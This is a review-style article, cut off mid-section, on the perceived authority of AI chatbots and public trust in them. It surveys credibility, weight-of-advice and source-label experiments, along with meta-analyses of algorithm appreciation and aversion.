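# Perceived authority of AI systems and how public trust in them changes over time

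## What does it mean to trust an AI too much or too little?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions in ordinary language. People now ask these chatbots questions about symptoms, contracts and homework that they once took to a doctor, a lawyer, a reference book or a search engine. People usually give a doctor's answer extra weight because it comes from a doctor. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether people give extra weight to an AI's answer in the same way, and whether they should.

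The perceived authority of a source is how far people treat its word as a reason to believe something, whether or not it deserves this. People trust an AI system too much when they give it more authority than its accuracy warrants, and too little when they give it less. Both errors occurred with automated systems before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, describes an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

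### Source credibility

Psychologists learned early how to separate the effect of a message from the effect of its named source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on current controversies, including one on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Some students read that article under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had called trustworthy in a questionnaire five days before. Others read it under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which 1.3% had called trustworthy. Because the text was identical, only the name could explain a difference in its effect.

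The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings of an article. Opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of readings under the trusted names and 6.6% under the distrusted names (moves toward it minus moves away). The effect varied a good deal by topic. For submarines the net figures were 36.0% and zero, while an article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under the distrusted name. The name changed how far students accepted what they had learned, but they learned the facts about equally well either way, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly under the trusted names and 81.5% under the distrusted ones.

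Four weeks later the gap had almost gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts of about 12% and 14% respectively. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it spontaneously with the source. They also noted in a footnote that, without a neutral baseline, comparing trusted and distrusted sources cannot show whether the trusted name made the content more persuasive or the distrusted name made it less so.

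### When deferring makes sense

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that it is often rational to believe a claim because of who made it. Suppose that one person has done the work needed to gather evidence for a claim. A second person does not have this evidence, and perhaps could not follow it, but has good reasons to think that the first person did the work. The second person is then justified in believing the claim. Hardwig believed in relativity for this kind of reason, although he had been unable to master freshman calculus. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is far more to know than anyone has the time or talent to check.

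The weak point is the choice of expert. A layperson can spot an obvious quack, but it generally takes a doctor's knowledge to judge a doctor. Asking other experts for a recommendation helps, but the layperson then depends on them too. Hardwig replied that even a lesser expert will usually know better than the layperson, but this relies on his definition of an expert as someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. Chatbots have no comparable training and licensing, so the case for deferring to one has to rest mainly on how often it is right.

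*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the case where an AI system is more reliable than its user. If the system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the user answers 70, the user gains by overruling it only if they can pick out its five errors. Some philosophers conclude that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of such a source. Lange thinks this goes too far with AI. A system may miss something the user knows, its workings are hard to inspect, and people can mistake its general success for infallibility. He adds that AI systems show none of the hesitation that reveals when a human expert is unsure. This is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which can write out doubts and reasons, though these may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

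His own proposal is to defer by default to a system with an established advantage, while treating its output as one strong reason among others. The user should hold back in four cases:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has a relevant reason that the system probably did not consider.

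The first condition is the hard one to meet with a general-purpose chatbot, because it will answer questions on almost any subject and few users know which subjects anyone has tested it on.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, an action or a quality of the thing trusted. Lee and See distinguished these, and most later research follows them. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or helpful when one cannot be sure. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on an answer or adopting it. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system and depends on what it can do. For a chatbot that answers factual questions, it depends largely on how often the answers are correct.

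In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, that attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. Time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect what the person does. A student with an essay due in an hour may paste in an answer she half doubts. A pharmacist who thinks highly of a chatbot may still look up every dose, because a mistake could kill someone.

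Studies of chatbot users show the same separation between trust and behavior. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, and relied less on the human experts they trusted more, because the AI was socially easier to approach. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. Only 36.6% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and 67.3% said that they double-check before acting on them. Users who reported more trust did not report noticeably less checking, as the correlation between the two answers was 0.01. The study measured each with a single question, which adds noise and pushes correlations toward zero, so the result rules out a moderate or strong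 link but not a weak one.

Perceived authority is distinct from liking or using a system, since a person can do both without ranking its word above an expert's. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports a questionnaire completed by 610 people, with recruitment starting from computer science students in Milan and spreading outward. It asked about trust in automation in general and about whether an AI should replace experts or judge a criminal case. The significant correlations between general trust and these views on AI authority ranged only from 0.15 to 0.26. The data were collected between November 2022 and January 2024, when AI chatbots were new to most people.

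Attitudes, behavior and trustworthiness call for different kinds of study. Surveys can measure attitudes well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a 12-item trust questionnaire and a three-item short form, and scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was. Researchers can also survey thousands of people year after year to track public opinion. But surveys are a poor guide to behavior, since people may misremember or flatter themselves. An experiment gives someone a particular answer and records what they do with it. Records of real conversations give partial evidence of both attitudes and behavior. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of such records, notes that they show what users type next but not most private beliefs or later decisions. To measure trustworthiness, researchers have to check the answers against the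 truth, because heavy use of a chatbot is not evidence that its answers are good.

### Measuring the weight of an answer

The standard experiment is the judge-advisor design, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The participant is the "judge" and begins by making an estimate alone, say of the percentage of a country's electricity that comes from dams. An advisor's estimate then appears on the screen, and the judge gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance toward the advice that the judge travels:

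weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 40, the advice 60 and the final estimate 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative number, which many researchers round up to zero, making average weights a little too high. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Such a trial can't be used to measure influence, because the judge could not have moved any closer to the advice.

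When people revise an estimate after getting advice, they tend to move less than halfway towards the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. It usually makes the revised estimate less accurate than it could be, because the average of two independent and equally good guesses tends to be better than either. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that knowledgeable people discount advice more, and that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first estimate. This effect of distance can distort comparisons between advisors. If someone's first estimate is 40, and a doctor advises 90 while an AI advises 60, the doctor may get less weight merely because 90 is further from 40.

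Researchers avoid the trap as Hovland and Weiss did, by holding the content fixed and changing only the source label, the statement of who produced the answer. The difference in weight between two labels on identical content is the authority premium. Suppose everyone first estimates 40 and then sees the advice 60. People who believe a doctor gave the advice finish at 52 on average, a weight of 0.6, while people who believe an AI gave it finish at 50, a weight of 0.5. The AI's premium relative to a doctor is −0.1. If a third group believes the advice came from another participant and finishes at 46, a weight of 0.3, the AI's premium relative to a layperson is +0.2. Because the premium depends on the comparison, it can be interpreted only when the comparison is stated. Some of the disagreement between studies of algorithm aversion (preferring human advice to a machine's) and algorithm appreciation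 (the reverse) could arise because they compare the machine with different kinds of people.

A premium also doesn't show whether the AI deserves the extra weight. If the AI in the example were more accurate than the doctor on this kind of question, people would be wrong to give it less.

### One hundred answers

Judging whether someone trusts an AI too much requires knowing how accurate the AI is. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Suppose an AI gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. The user's acceptance rate is 90%, the overreliance rate is 70% (14 of 20), and the underreliance rate is 5% (4 of 80).

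The 90% on its own reveals none of this. With an AI that was right 90 times in 100, a user could accept 90 answers and make no mistake at all. Even when the AI's accuracy is known to be 80%, quite different users can arrive at the same total:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% |
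| A more discerning user | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| A user who accepts at random | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Calibrated trust is high where a system is accurate and low where it is not. Accepting the right number of answers does not ensure this. If an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts 80 at random, the user will accept on average 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Lee and See therefore say that trust should also rise and fall with the system's ability and be specific to the task. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time about history and 60% of the time about local bus routes, a single level of trust will be wrong for at least one of them.

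A user can also be selective and gain nothing. If the user in the example had accepted everything, 80 answers would have been right. By rejecting ten, the user lost four right answers, and will end up with more than 80 only by finding the correct answer to at least five of the six wrong ones.

The count of 14 accepted wrong answers may still overstate the AI's influence, because the user might have made some of the same mistakes alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds this ambiguity in the traditional scoring method, which about half of them used. Most of the others counted only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was correct, but not both. They measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI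 was wrong. This is a better test of judgement, but it requires a first answer from everyone, and few people write down a guess before opening a chatbot. The evidence is also limited because participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used a simulated AI.

These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a conversation has no single moment of acceptance. An answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, have no known correct answer against which to count errors. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues would look at outcomes and ask, perhaps weeks later, whether the person who relied on the chatbot got what they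 wanted.

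## Does an answer gain weight when people are told it comes from an AI?

When researchers change only the source label on an answer, the effect depends heavily on which human source they compare with the machine. People often give a computer's estimate more weight than one from a group of laypeople, but they usually give an AI's answer less weight than one from a nurse or a medical committee.

### Algorithms and other laypeople

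The best-known evidence that an answer gains weight when attributed to an AI is older than today's chatbots. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes an experiment in which 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds (one pound below the true weight), and guessed again. Some participants read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only averaged the guesses.

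Participants moved 0.45 of the way to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 0.30 when they thought other people had. The algorithm's premium over laypeople was therefore +0.15. It was similar in four other comparisons:

| Task | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight (202 people) | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions (215) | 0.37 | 0.21 | +0.16 |
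| Predicting romantic attraction (286) | 0.38 | 0.26 | +0.12 |
| Guessing weight, with one other participant as the human adviser (102) | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| A visual estimate, with the number of people behind the advice stated (671) | 0.34 | 0.24 | +0.10 |

Logg and colleagues chose romantic attraction because it was the most subjective topic they could think of. Participants read about a fictional Julia or Mike and predicted how attractive and funny that character would find a person in a photograph. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict the outcome. On average, the academics expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm, but it got about 0.12 less.

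None of the participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which matters because Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after watching it err. Many earlier studies had also asked people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, so choosing their own could reflect both doubts about machines and a high opinion of themselves. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, who had to estimate how a US state ranked for airline passengers and could choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate and by 66% when it was their own. However, participants read that the algorithm was a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts" and read no such praise of the other participant.

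Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The public again gave more weight to advice when told it came from an algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to any advice. This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Among participants told the advice came from an algorithm, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

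Even the people who favoured the algorithm relied on it too little. In the experiment with 671 people, participants knew that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314. Simple averaging would give one person's advice a weight of 0.5, while an average of 314 guesses should get a weight close to 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they underweighted the person by 0.26 and the algorithm by 0.66.

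These premiums are about as large as the one people give to a human adviser with good credentials. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 346 results from 129 datasets. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A favourable description therefore added about 11 percentage points over a neutral one and 16 over an unfavourable one, compared with 10 to 16 points for the algorithm over laypeople. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed. It also does not show whether people would give more weight to an algorithm than to an expert, because Logg and colleagues mostly compared their algorithm with ordinary participants.

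### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments found that people preferred humans, and several teams have pooled the results to find out why. They express each result as a standardised difference (*d*), which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here, a positive *d* means that people favoured the AI.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer an AI only when they both think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for an answer tailored to the individual. Where both conditions held, people favoured the AI (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere they favoured humans by a wider margin (*d* = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). MIT's *How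 we really judge AI* (2025), an account of this work, gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of tasks where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they resist it.

High capability was not enough on its own. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the situations into four groups, splitting each condition at its median:

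| Perceived AI capability | Perceived need for personalization | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 |
| High | High | −0.36 |
| Low | High | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 |

The conditions predict averages much better than single studies. Even in the most favourable group, the range expected to contain 80% of new results ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study there could easily find a preference for humans. The weight-guessing task fits the framework well because it involves calculation and has one right answer for everybody. Matchmaking fits less well, because predicting what Julia will like seems to require knowing her, yet people still gave the algorithm more weight.

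Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, and stronger in what people said than in what they did. It was stronger when each participant saw only one of the two sources, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Chatbots have no body, and the people who use them most live in countries with high internet use, so these patterns give little reason to expect people to especially favor them.

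These averages may not apply to chatbots, for two reasons. The articles that Qin and colleagues list appeared between 2000 and 2022, so their participants had seen at most the beginnings of public chatbot use. The studies also cover self-driving cars, restaurant robots and software that screens job applicants, and a preference for humans in such a study is not strictly a negative authority premium. Someone who wants a human to read her job application may want a fair hearing, and could still believe an AI's factual answers.

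*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a separate analysis of 287 effects from 136 studies, found a smaller overall effect. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to an AI than to a human doing the same job (*d* = −0.15, from −0.22 to −0.08). The results varied widely, with the middle half between −0.43 and 0.26. Acceptance was higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human, and lower for moral decisions and for tasks involving sensitive personal data.

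Some of their findings suggest that people would be more accepting of a chatbot. With other differences held constant, acceptance was higher for general-purpose systems than for specialised ones, and higher for systems that advise than for systems that act. But it was lower for systems with a human appearance or human-like language, and every chatbot uses human-like language. Only 18 of the 287 effects involved these human-like systems and only 37 involved general-purpose ones, so the findings are a weak basis for predicting how people will treat ChatGPT.

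### Acting on advice and judging it

It may also matter whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that drew this distinction. People generally preferred a human's recommendation when they had to decide whether to follow it, but the analysis found no significant difference between human and AI when they only evaluated the content as bystanders. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but rated an AI's plan just as highly if they did not have to act on it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote from people's own lives.

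Other evidence partly supports this. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. Li and colleagues found that the raw averages for behaviour (−0.17) and attitudes (−0.12) were too close to tell apart, but acceptance was clearly lower for behaviour once they adjusted for other differences between the studies.

The experiments on algorithm appreciation seem to contradict this, because their participants did act on the advice. They changed their estimates, often with a prize for accuracy, and gave the algorithm more weight. The prizes could be one explanation. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI more readily when a study rewarded good performance, and a reward gives people a reason to set aside their dislike of a source they think is accurate. Another could be the remoteness of the decisions, in the sense the marketing researchers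 meant. People who guess a stranger's weight badly lose at most a chance at ten dollars, while a bad health plan can do lasting harm.

### Nurses, vaccination experts and AI

If bystanders really were indifferent between human and AI advice, then people reading about someone else's medical problem should not care who gave the answer. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found that they did care. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults conversations between a fictional patient and one of three advisers. The adviser was a licensed nurse on a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol and about going to hospital with chest discomfort:

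| Adviser | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

Participants rated the AI nurse 0.40 points lower than the human nurse on credibility and 0.16 points lower on whether the patient should follow the advice. The AI nurse was presented as medically specialized, but its ratings did not differ significantly from ChatGPT's on either question. Participants still rated the AI's advice slightly above the scale's "moderate" point.

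Higher stakes did not detectably widen the gap, which was about the same for the question about eggs as for the one about chest discomfort, where a mistake could be fatal. Participants found correct but counterintuitive advice less credible than advice that matched common sense, and this difference grew with the stakes, from 0.20 points for diet to 0.48 points for chest discomfort. It was about the same size whoever gave the advice. The stakes were imaginary, so a person with actual chest pain might react differently.

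Some participants valued the nurse's licence more than others. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "home remedies are often better than a doctor's". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18), and ChatGPT's ratings showed no such link. The researchers suggest that sceptics may like a source that has medical knowledge but is outside the medical profession. This result was exploratory and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

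Rating the AI lower may be reasonable rather than prejudiced, even when the words are identical. Hardwig's argument about experts implies that a reader who cannot check medical advice has good reason to count a licence as evidence. Participants also weren't told how accurate either AI was. Because every participant saw a label, the experiment can't show whether the nurse's name raised the ratings or the AI's name lowered them.

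In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl showed 1,029 people in Germany a single argument for the flu vaccine, written by medical experts. Below it, participants saw the name of ChatGPT, the name of Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination, both names, or no name. On a five-point scale, readers who saw the committee's name rated the argument 0.40 points stronger than readers who saw ChatGPT's. Readers who saw no name rated it 0.22 points stronger than those who saw ChatGPT's, though the margin of error reached almost to zero. The difference between the committee's name and no name was not significant. The evidence that ChatGPT's name lowered ratings of the argument's strength is therefore better than the evidence that the committee's name raised them. When readers judged whether the argument was correct, all three differences were significant, in the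 same order.

Readers rated the argument 0.25 points weaker when it was attributed to both the expert committee and ChatGPT than when it was attributed to the committee alone, and not significantly stronger than when it was attributed to ChatGPT alone. The gap between ratings under the expert and AI labels was larger among people who trusted the committee more, but it was not smaller among people who trusted AI more. The participants were older and better educated than the German population, and about half had never used a tool like ChatGPT, so regular users might react less strongly.

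### Separating the label from the text

Outside an experiment, a chatbot's advice differs from an expert's in wording as well as in name, so people may prefer the expert's advice for either reason. In an earlier survey, Beckmann and colleagues showed 294 people eight arguments for the flu vaccine without any names, four from medical institutions and four from an early version of ChatGPT. Readers rated the institutions' arguments as stronger and more correct, even though they saw no labels. The result may not hold for other subjects or later systems. In the pilot study of *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, business students and ethics experts found ethical advice from LLMs as valuable as a human expert's.

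*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) varied the style and the label of advice independently. The study used advice on eight personal finance problems, written in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the structured style of a certified financial planner, and the informal style of an online forum, which appeals to personal experience. For each problem, the facts, figures, core reasoning and recommendation were the same in all three styles. Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice on ten questions. One group saw correct labels, another saw none, and a third saw false ones, such as the planner's label on advice in the AI style.

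Participants who saw no labels rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of the ten questions. The largest gap (*d* = 0.60) was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. The planner's style kept its advantage when correct labels were added, and the labels did not significantly change the size of that advantage.

False labels had a larger effect. When advice in the AI style was attributed to the planner or the forum, participants thought it fitted the situation better and was of higher overall quality than when it had no label (*d* = 0.42 for both). In a descriptive comparison, the increase was slightly larger for the planner's name alone (0.47 for both). A correct label also improved ratings of fit, by 0.40, so people may have been responding partly to the presence of any label. The increase in overall quality is better evidence that a human name affects ratings,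 because correct labels did not significantly increase ratings of quality. Kapadia and colleagues found no comparable increase in how far participants said they would trust the advice or rely on it.

The same researchers looked more closely at the data in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026). The planner's label mainly raised ratings of how knowledgeable the source seemed, which is close to perceived authority. Style affected more ratings, including how clear and safe the advice seemed. But style, labels and the type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and willingness to rely on the advice.

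These results show that people can still prefer expert advice when the expert isn't named. They don't show that real financial planners write better than AI systems. An AI generated the AI-style advice, and the researchers then wrote the other two versions by hand, so some of the planner's advantage may be due to the researchers' careful writing.

### Bad arguments under a human name

The studies so far used sound content, so a lower rating for the AI's answer could be a mistake. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) included content that deserved a low rating. In January 2026, 505 US adults rated how logical 32 comments on news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw all the comments under one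 of four labels, or with no label.

| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the sound comments about equally under every label, but they found the bad arguments much more convincing under the human labels. They rated fallacies 0.82 points lower when the label named an AI rather than a human, and readers who saw the AI label were better at telling good arguments from bad. Participants in the two groups with mainly human authorship finished in about 25 minutes, and the others in about 28. Nahar and colleagues think that a human name led people to read less critically. Kapadia and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in their study of financial advice, where the differences between writing styles were most visible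 under an AI label.

The large gap between the human label and no label is harder to explain. Most people would presumably assume a person wrote an ordinary comment on a news site, so a label confirming this should change little. Participants in 2026 may have suspected an AI unless told otherwise, or the label may have drawn their attention from the argument to the writer. Until someone repeats the experiment, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

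### Does AI have an expert's authority?

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of sports assessments during the 2024 Olympic Games, found that participants were slightly more confident in their own assessments, by about 0.1 on the study's scale, when the information they received was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert. Leib and colleagues (2024) tested whether written advice could make people more dishonest. Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased it by about 15%, and telling people whether an AI or a human had written the advice did not change their behaviour. The *Replication Report* on that study reproduced its main results from the original data, which checks the calculations but adds no new participants.

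The table shows the AI label's premium in each comparison. The units differ, so only the signs can be compared across rows.

| AI compared with | Task | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other laypeople | Numerical estimates and forecasts | +0.10 to +0.16 in weight of advice | Logg and colleagues |
| An expert | Sports assessments | About +0.1 in confidence | *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* |
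| A human writer | Advice about honesty | No effect found | *Replication Report* |
| No label | Fallacious comments | +0.13 points of 5, close to zero | Nahar and colleagues |
| A human writer | Fallacious comments | −0.82 points of 5 | Nahar and colleagues |
| No label | Argument for vaccination | −0.22 points of 5 | Beckmann and colleagues |
| Vaccination experts | Argument for vaccination | −0.40 points of 5 | Beckmann and colleagues |
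| A licensed nurse | Health advice | −0.32 (ChatGPT) and −0.40 (AI nurse) points of 5 | Landrum and colleagues |

When a task looks like calculation, people can give an answer more weight if it is labelled as coming from an AI rather than a layperson. They usually give it less weight than an answer from a recognised expert. The one positive result in the comparison with experts concerns people's confidence in themselves, which can rise even when they have not moved closer to the advice. The evidence does not support the general claim that an AI label adds weight to an answer as an expert's name does. High stakes do not easily explain the lower weight given to AI answers, because the gap in health advice did not grow with the danger and the largest gap was for comments on the news.

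The positive results come mostly from numerical tasks that compared AI with lay advisers, and the negative ones from written advice or arguments, often compared with an expert's. This makes it hard to tell whether the task or the comparison explains the difference. An experiment that labeled both a numerical estimate and a piece of medical advice as coming from an expert, a layperson or an AI would show which matters more. The newer studies also mostly asked people to rate a single short text. Someone who has chosen to ask a chatbot a question, and can ask it another, may give its answers more weight than a survey participant would.

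### Is the gap shrinking?

Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI relative to humans rose by 0.020 in *d* for each later year of publication, after adjusting for other recorded differences between the studies. If that rate continued, an average gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. But the estimate compares different studies from different years, and the systems and questions researchers chose changed along with public opinion. The adjustment can't remove the effects of differences that Li and colleagues didn't record.

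More recent reviews still find some reluctance. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 943 effects from studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing, and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 1,191 effects and writes that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. The experiments with nurses and with fallacies both found clear gaps, even though they took place in 2025 and 2026, when chatbots were already familiar.

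Familiarity with AI may not close the gap by itself. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people with more experience of generative AI thought both the AI advisers and the human nurse were more competent, and the difference between the advisers did not shrink significantly. For a firm answer, researchers would need to repeat one label experiment over several years, with the same texts and the same kind of participants.

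## What in an AI's answer makes it seem authoritative?

People usually think less of written advice once they learn that an AI produced it. But every ChatGPT answer carries the same name, so the name cannot explain why a user believes one answer and doubts the next. The wording, length, links and tone do vary between answers, and they can make an answer seem authoritative even when no label names its author.

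### Medical answers without a label

In an early test, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Because GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, the study is evidence about readers more than about the accuracy of current systems.

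In the first experiment, 98 laypeople each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They did about as well as chance, guessing correctly for 50% of doctors' answers, 53% of accurate AI answers and 50% of inaccurate ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Another 96 people rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. They found the accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow their advice. The "inaccurate" group included any answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes", so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong.

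Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors on the forum tend to volunteer their answers and may have aimed to be useful rather than thorough. One doctor's reply, on how a football player should tape his fingers, contains several spelling mistakes, while the AI's reply has none. Participants found the AI's answers slightly easier to understand (about 4.5 against 4.3 out of 5), although the two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. Fluent prose may explain part of the AI's advantage, but Shekar and colleagues did not vary fluency separately.

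Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and varied the label as well as the text. They showed health information to 142 people, most of them under 35, who rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Some of the labels were false:

| Who wrote the text | Trust when labelled as a professional's | Trust when labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

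Readers trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals' text, by 0.08 points on average, but labeling a text as professional added 0.22 points. When the texts were labeled correctly, readers trusted the professionals' more. Two of the researchers had screened the AI's answers against the professionals' and removed any with harmful content. The later study therefore confirms that readers like AI-written text, but it doesn't show that they would accept GPT-4's mistakes as readily as participants accepted GPT-3's.

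### The machine heuristic

The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar and his colleagues use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more accurate, objective and precise than people. Someone who takes this shortcut may accept an answer because it comes from a machine, without examining its content.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sundar's team looked for the effect in patients whose doctor and AI disagreed. The team gave 135 US adults an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. Participants found the recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed,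 they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

Disagreement made people especially uncertain if they believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. A second opinion from another human could also have raised doubts, so this link to beliefs about machines is the study's main evidence for the machine heuristic. The study compared an AI that agreed with an AI that disagreed, so it does not show whether an AI's dissent has more influence than a colleague's. The effects also appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. Splitting 135 people this way leaves few in each group, so the pattern needs to be tested in a larger sample.

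The subject of a question may also activate the belief. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to play a question-and-answer game with five AI agents, each covering one subject. Players saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points.

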